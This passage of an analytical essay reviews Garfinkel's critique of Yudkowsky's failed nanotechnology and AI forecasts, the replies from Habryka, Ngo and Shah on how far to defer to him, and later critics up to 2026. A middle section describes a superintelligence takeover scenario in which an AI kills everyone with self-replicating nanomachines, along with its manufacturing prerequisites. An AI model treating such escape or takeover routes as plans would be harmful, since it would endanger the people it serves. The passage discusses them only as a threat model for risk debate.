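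Even so, a forecast made at 20 is weaker evidence about a man of 42 than one made at 40 would be. Garfinkel's most useful material on this point dates from about 2005, when Yudkowsky was in his mid-twenties and looking for programmers. Yudkowsky wrote then that he had a theory of AI considerably deeper than anything he had published, and that it might let the project get by with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. The passage suggests that he was still confident in his own designs several years after his teens, though it is not another failed forecast, because he gave no date in it.

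### Whether a retraction cancels the miss

Yudkowsky had disowned the early forecasts long before 2022. Habryka said Yudkowsky had done so dozens of times, and quoted a line from Yudkowsky's website that asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. Another commenter thought this was irrelevant, because Garfinkel had not attributed the old views to the present-day Yudkowsky and because withdrawing a bad prediction does not change the fact that someone made it.

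The failed predictions matter here only as a guide to how far people should trust Yudkowsky's next one. One of his defenders made this point, saying that people should trust him less if he had blamed the failure on bad luck and said he would make the same forecast again from the same evidence, and more if he had visibly learned from it. Garfinkel asked whether he had learned from it. He had looked for a post in which Yudkowsky said that he had spent years expecting extinction from nanotechnology, had been wrong, and had changed how he forecast the risk from AI as a result, but could not find one.

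A defender pointed Garfinkel to the imaginary dialogue of December 2021 and read it as an admission that Yudkowsky had not known enough about cognitive biases or probability distributions and would not make the same mistakes today. This reading is too generous, since Yudkowsky excuses the missing distributions in the dialogue and says little about nanotechnology. But he does admit the error about AI, so Garfinkel's claim that Yudkowsky had never publicly acknowledged these failures was too broad.

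In 2001 Yudkowsky was proud to name dates and risk being wrong. By 2022, in a passage that Jotto999 quotes, he considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be stupider than his intuitions. This change may be sensible after his earlier dates had failed, but it also makes his later forecasts harder to check. Jotto999 objected that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found, and that Yudkowsky could not know whether his intuitions were any good if he never tested them. Jotto999 did praise him for making bets about AI with Christiano and the economist Bryan Caplan.

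Habryka's reply was stronger on the disputable examples. Yudkowsky still believes that AI progress will be sudden and that coherence arguments are sound. Garfinkel can argue that these beliefs are wrong, but it makes no sense to fault Yudkowsky for not admitting mistakes he does not think he made. The complaint about acknowledgement therefore applies only to nanotechnology and the early dates for AI.

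### Cherry-picking

Habryka was confident that he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. He added that critics could attack Yudkowsky's early opinions only because Yudkowsky had been honest enough to write them down. He also disliked the post's title because he thought it suggested an impartial study of how far to defer to Yudkowsky, when the post was a list of failures.

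Garfinkel answered that he had chosen a bland title to keep the discussion calm, and that he had called the examples "cherry-picked" in their heading. He had also written that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He agreed that picking out somebody's failures is normally bad, but hoped it was fair here because readers already respected Yudkowsky very highly and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. Jotto999 similarly argued that Garfinkel's list was not a proper track record either, but that when somebody without one suggests he has been doing well, it is reasonable to point out his apparent mistakes.

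Garfinkel was open about what he was doing, but anyone who makes enough forecasts will get some badly wrong, so a list of failures cannot show that Yudkowsky is a worse forecaster than other people. To show that, Garfinkel would have needed to go through other people's old forecasts in the same way. Habryka's reply also lacks this comparison, since he said he could produce an equally bad list for somebody else but did not do so.

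Garfinkel had a good reason for using such old examples. Forecasts about transformative technologies can take decades to succeed or fail, so the clear failures will usually be old ones. This also means that the clearest evidence about a living forecaster tends to come from his youth, and that evidence is the least informative about him now.

The selection of examples matters most for Garfinkel's broader impression that a dramatic, confident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that these beliefs had either failed or come to look overconfident. Habryka described the evidence as two examples from when Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens and three arguments on which alignment researchers disagree. By his description, all the undisputed failures come from one early stage. They are also closely connected, because Yudkowsky's early dates for AI depended partly on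 his early dates for nanotechnology, so they should count as rather less than two separate failures.

Habryka went too far, however, when he doubted that the AI forecast had been overconfident at all. He thought the institute's range of 2005 to 2020 sounded like a 70% interval, but Yudkowsky himself had put the figure at 90%.

### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel later called his failure to explain how he chose the examples a significant oversight. A few years before writing the post, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the movement's history, and had come to think that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. For the post, he wanted to identify the main prediction behind Yudkowsky's work at each stage, and used the examples that immediately came to mind. He then saw that he could not show that these were the main ones, and that with more thought he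 would probably want to add some that reflected better on Yudkowsky. He did not want to take the time for a thorough survey, so he dropped the claim that these were the main predictions and called the examples cherry-picked.

The claim he dropped would have made a stronger argument. Anybody can find a few failures among hundreds of forecasts, but only a handful of beliefs direct years of a person's work, and it would be significant if most of Yudkowsky's had failed. The claim holds up well for the years around 2000, because Yudkowsky timed his plans around the race against nanotechnology. It is much harder to defend for the later stages, because the beliefs that guided his work then were about AI and people still disagree about them.

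Garfinkel made a larger concession about his conclusion that Yudkowsky's failed forecasts at least offset his long experience. He had given little argument for this, and he accepted that readers could fairly regard his central thesis as "importantly under-supported". He said that he should either have defended it properly or presented the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are. He was also prepared to drop the coherence arguments, because Habryka and the AI researcher Rohin Shah had pointed out a more favourable reading of them. He limited his criticism about sudden AI progress to the very high confidence that some people had in it in the 2000s.

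Garfinkel still thought that Yudkowsky has a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that the nanotechnology forecast was especially relevant because it was so similar to Yudkowsky's current forecast about AI. He did not accept that Yudkowsky's achievements answered this charge. Commenters had pointed out that Yudkowsky was warning about AI when almost nobody else took the danger seriously. Garfinkel thought that this gave Yudkowsky's views some extra weight, but that other evidence could easily outweigh it. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did. People who take up a theory early may be attached to it, and some of them are early only because they become certain too easily.

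He thought that Yudkowsky's influence mattered even less. If Yudkowsky had published none of his writing, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, he would have had no influence, yet there would be just as much reason to trust his judgement. This shows that influence in itself is no evidence of accuracy. But some of the people Yudkowsky influenced were capable researchers who examined his arguments and came to agree with parts of them. Their agreement is some evidence that he was right about those parts, and it would be equally good evidence if the ideas had come from the storm.

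## How much the old misses should count: the dispute from 2022 to 2026

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Garfinkel was holding Yudkowsky to the wrong standard. Commenting under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he agreed that some people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight and that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. But he thought people should judge a pioneer mainly by the ideas he found. He argued that pioneering work is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry." In his view, most people with cleaner records had them because they had never made any big claims.

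Ngo added that effective altruists had moved a long way toward Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade, and he found this more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. The shift is good evidence only if it came from his arguments and not, as Garfinkel feared, from trust in him.

Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. Effective altruists already took the risk from AI seriously, so they now needed to know whether it was closer to 5% or 99%. Ngo worried that people who mostly repeat an average of everyone else's views will look better calibrated than people who report what they worked out for themselves. Readers who then defer to the first group will be deferring to people who are themselves deferring. That is a good reason to keep reading original thinkers, but not to adopt their probabilities.

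### Whether the exact number matters

Rohin Shah thought Ngo's position suited researchers, who look for new ideas, better than people who have to divide up a budget. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of extinction from AI at 99.99%. If AI is that likely to kill everyone anyway, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone has only a ten-thousandth of the value it would have without the risk from AI. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, which would leave the work with more than half its value.

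Ngo answered that Shah had borrowed one of Yudkowsky's beliefs and left out another, his pessimism about how much good money can do in AI safety. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the same sum could either remove a 5% risk of extinction from pandemics or fully fund research on AI alignment. By the figures Shah had heard, the alignment research would raise humanity's chance of survival by at most 0.01 percentage points and the pandemic work would raise it by 0.0005, so alignment would do up to 20 times as much good. For someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 50% and thinks the research would cut it by 10 points, the gains are 10 points from alignment and 2.5 from the pandemic work, a ratio of four. The two estimates of the pandemic work's value differ 5,000-fold, but the estimates of how it compares with alignment differ only about fivefold.

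Shah had also asked whether there should be an organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems, and Ngo used this as a worked example. He assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research agenda were true, and that Yudkowsky gave them a 90% chance while he himself gave them 10%. Trusting only one of the two men would change the value ninefold. But Ngo proposed halving Yudkowsky's 90% to allow for overconfidence, and then giving the result 30% of the weight:

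0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The chance roughly doubles, from 10% to 20.5%. Ngo thought that differences of this size should rarely decide a grant in a field as uncertain as AI alignment.

Shah called this a crazy way to work out cost-effectiveness. By the same method, two people who gave deworming programmes a 70% and a 50% chance of working as promised could disagree about their value by a factor of only 1.4. He was right that the method leaves out how much good each option does if it works. It also makes it almost impossible to find large differences between options, which is the reason for comparing charities.

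Ngo then described a different way of deferring, in which people would draw up a plan based on each adviser's view of the world and divide the available resources among the plans according to how much they trusted each adviser. Shah agreed that this was reasonable and that most of his calculations did not apply to it. But he pointed out that reducing trust in one adviser from 50% to 30% would still shift a fifth of the resources to other plans. Ngo expected a smaller effect, because the supporters of each plan could concede matters they cared little about. Shah replied that they would all want money and staff, and that bargaining would not create more of either.

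They also disagreed about how to decide whom to trust. Ngo wanted to judge people by how well their past recommendations would have worked, and to treat the accuracy of their beliefs as a rough substitute. For example, he said, someone who sees a 50% chance of nanotechnology within a decade and someone who sees a 90% chance will probably both recommend working on it. Shah thought past recommendations were the better guide in principle but very hard to evaluate. Ngo considered Yudkowsky an easy case because Yudkowsky had got people working on alignment much earlier. Shah thought this was probably a benefit overall, but he knew of several machine-learning researchers who had dismissed the whole subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

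Yudkowsky's 1999 position does worse on Ngo's test than on Garfinkel's. At the time, he recommended building a superhuman AI as fast as possible without being picky about what kind, which by his own later views could have killed everyone. That recommendation also depended heavily on his predicted dates for nanotechnology. His later recommendation, to work on alignment, does much better on Ngo's test.

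By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed that getting the direction right matters more than stating exact probabilities, and that nobody should use a scoring formula to decide whom to trust. Shah still thought that Garfinkel's examples were relevant and that how much trust to give someone mattered a great deal to anyone making decisions now. Ngo later wrote a longer account of deference, but he did not expect it to settle their disagreement.

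### What one miss is worth

Neither of them worked out how much a single failed forecast should lower trust in a forecaster. The answer depends on how the critic found the failure. In another invented example, 100 forecasters are prone to false alarms and 100 are sound. A critic checks one important early prediction by each of them and finds a bad miss for 80 of the prone forecasters and 30 of the sound ones. The chance that a forecaster with a bad miss is prone to false alarms is then 80 in 110, or 73%, up from 50%.

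Suppose the critic instead spends years reading everything each forecaster wrote and picks out the worst prediction. This search might find an equally bad miss for 95 of the prone forecasters and 80 of the sound ones. The chance that a forecaster with such a miss is prone is then 95 in 175, or 54%, so finding the miss barely changes the estimate.

Garfinkel's case is somewhere in between. He had read a great deal of old material and chose the examples that came to mind, which resembles the long search. But Yudkowsky had planned years of work around the nanotechnology forecast, so anyone checking the main beliefs of his early career would have come across it. For that example, the higher figure is probably the better estimate. A second, independent miss of the same kind would raise 73% to 88%, but his early dates for AI add less because they were not independent of the nanotechnology forecast.

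The young Yudkowsky's errors also fit a tendency to hold strong opinions about dramatic technologies better than a tendency to raise false alarms. In March 1999, an Extropian posting as den Otter told him that he overestimated the dangers of nanotechnology and underestimated the threat from superintelligent minds, a contest den Otter described as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". Yudkowsky thought at the time that superhuman AIs might well be no more hostile than humans who had made themselves superhuman. If his present view is right, his worst mistake in 1999 was underestimating the danger of AI.

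The two men argued again that November. Den Otter was "99.something %" sure that a fully rational AI would kill everyone if it came before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine two people with rival theories about a controversial event and no immediate evidence for either to use. One is 70% sure of his theory and the other is 99% sure. Yudkowsky asked which of them was more likely to be totally wrong. He plainly meant the second, and added that he did not think he was infallible. The point is fair and applies equally to the near-certainty of extinction that he expressed in 2022.

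### Nanotechnology in the present forecast

Soon after Garfinkel's post, a LessWrong commenter suggested that fear of AI was the fear of grey goo in another form. Yudkowsky's attention had moved to AI, the commenter argued, but in the catastrophe he described, tiny robots still consumed all living things. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* partly supports this. As an example of how a hostile superintelligence might win, he described it building "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that would run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at a set time.

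In September 2023 the pseudonymous physicist titotal looked into how close anyone was to building "diamondoid bacteria". According to *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), the phrase seemed to be Yudkowsky's own invention, but researchers had worked on assembling diamond-like structures by mechanically moving atoms. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group inspired by Drexler, began this work in the early 2000s and hoped to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

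Nearly all of the collaboration's publications were theoretical. One of them simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Friction can't hold an atom, so the tool has to form a chemical bond with the pair and then break that bond to release it. In the simulation, the better of two designs failed to leave the atoms on the surface four times out of five, although a later paper reported reliable results from a more advanced simulation. Only Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham attempted the experiments. The group spent ten months on diamond, got a few poor images of the surface, and switched to silicon. The collaboration seems to have faded away in the early 2010s.

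In the post, titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. The post quotes Yudkowsky's "no later than 2010" as an example of how over-optimistic supporters of the technology had been, and correctly treats it as a date for the technology.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this missed the main question, which was now whether a million superintelligences could produce nanotechnology within a few years. He agreed that the young Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to think ordinary human science would produce it within his lifetime. His "wild guess" was a 50% chance that the superintelligences could build some very powerful kind of nanofactory, and a 5% chance that it would use diamond-like materials.

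In titotal's view, the superintelligences would still need experiments, which would go at a human pace if humans ran the laboratories, and fully automated laboratories would take years to build. Kokotajlo thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year with a whole nation helping. They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to exist by 2030, which titotal called "a very wild claim". It looks less wild at the end of 2026 than it did then, though nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

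Yudkowsky said in the thread that he broadly endorsed Kokotajlo's reply and now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria instead. The new name was no improvement because, as titotal pointed out, covalent bonds hold together the molecules of every living bacterium. Kokotajlo had begun his reply by saying that the early view of nanotechnology was probably wrong, so Yudkowsky appears to have accepted that too, although he did not explain in his brief comment how he came to make the mistake.

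He has said elsewhere that a pandemic could not replace nanotechnology in his argument, because an AI that killed everyone with a virus would also lose the people who keep its computers running. It would first need its own means of manufacturing. Ordinary robots and factories might meet that need, but more slowly and in plain view. The failed forecast suggests that nanotechnology is harder than he thought, so it is some evidence against the fastest and most secret version of his scenario, though weaker evidence against extinction by AI in general.

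### How critics have retold the forecasts

Garfinkel's post became a standard reference for Yudkowsky's critics. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (April 2023) and *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (August 2023) both link to it. The August post was received much better on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it had a score of 47, than on LessWrong, where it had a score of minus 32.

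The forecasts reached a much wider public in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that people have often ignored warnings of catastrophe, as with leaded petrol and Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) replied that many predictions of catastrophe have also failed, such as Malthus's forecast of overpopulation and warnings about the Y2K computer bug. It added that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

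That reads his date for the technology as a date for extinction, which is a common mistake. Y2K is also an awkward example, because programmers spent years fixing the fault before it could do much harm. Nobody can defend the nanotechnology forecast that way, because there was never a dangerous machine to stop. Still, The Guardian sensibly concluded from the old forecast that a "serial doom-monger" can be overconfident and still be right.

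Yarrow Bouchard instead used the forecasts for satire in a January 2026 post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, which begins with Yudkowsky's plan to outrun nanotechnology and ends with a request for money. She argues that if the future could contain 10^52 lives, a 1 in 10^40 chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives today. At $3,000 a life, donors should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on friendly AI, and Bouchard offers to build it for $1 million a year. This is a good joke about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, but Yudkowsky was not doing that in 1999. He thought humanity would probably be destroyed, and anyone who believed him would have had reason to act without counting future lives.

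In the comments, Bouchard dropped the joke and made a better point. Stock pickers can measure exactly how they have done against the market, she wrote, yet many never check, or check only when they are ahead. She therefore saw no reason to trust anyone's memory of how well their informal AI predictions had turned out. Her argument also applies to critics who remember only the failures.

One quotation in circulation appears not to be genuine. An anonymous website of failed AI predictions quotes Yudkowsky as giving, in 1999, "a greater than 70% chance" that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2003 and 2015, and adds that by default it would kill everyone. The website cites Garfinkel's post, but the post doesn't contain the quotation, and no original has been found.

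The numbers probably come from Yudkowsky's message of March 1999, which gave a 30% chance of survival and dates of 2003 and 2015 for nanowar. Bouchard's post restates these as a "70%+" chance of extinction and a catastrophe between those years, and Garfinkel's summary of the forecast uses the phrase "by default". Somebody may have combined these and put quotation marks around the result. The figure roughly matches Yudkowsky's dates for the technology, because the ranges he published in 2000 imply a 65% to 95% chance for those years, but the quotation is not evidence of anything he wrote.

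### When forecasters expect too little

Lists of Yudkowsky's failures do not compare him with other forecasters, some of whom have recently made the opposite mistake. Even superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, have underestimated AI progress. This gives Ngo some support, because it suggests that a good record on other subjects is a poor reason to prefer someone's AI forecasts. It also makes it harder to dismiss a forecast of rapid progress merely for sounding dramatic. But these recent errors do not make Yudkowsky's date of 2008 any more reasonable.

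Faster progress than people expected is evidence about when superintelligence might arrive, but much less about whether it would kill everyone. The chance of extinction by 2040, for example, is roughly the chance that superintelligence arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. If rapid progress raises the chance of arrival from 40% to 80%, the chance of extinction by 2040 rises from 2% to 4% for someone who thinks superintelligence would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and from 38% to 76% for someone who puts that chance at 95%. Both have more reason to worry about the near future, but neither has learned that the other was wrong, because both would expect AI to become increasingly capable before a superintelligence existed.

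Fast progress could raise the second number a little by leaving less time for work on alignment, but that is an argument about the danger, which the speed of progress does not test. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast also made one claim about timing and another about danger. He was wrong about when the machines would arrive, but nobody has found out whether people would have used them to destroy the world.
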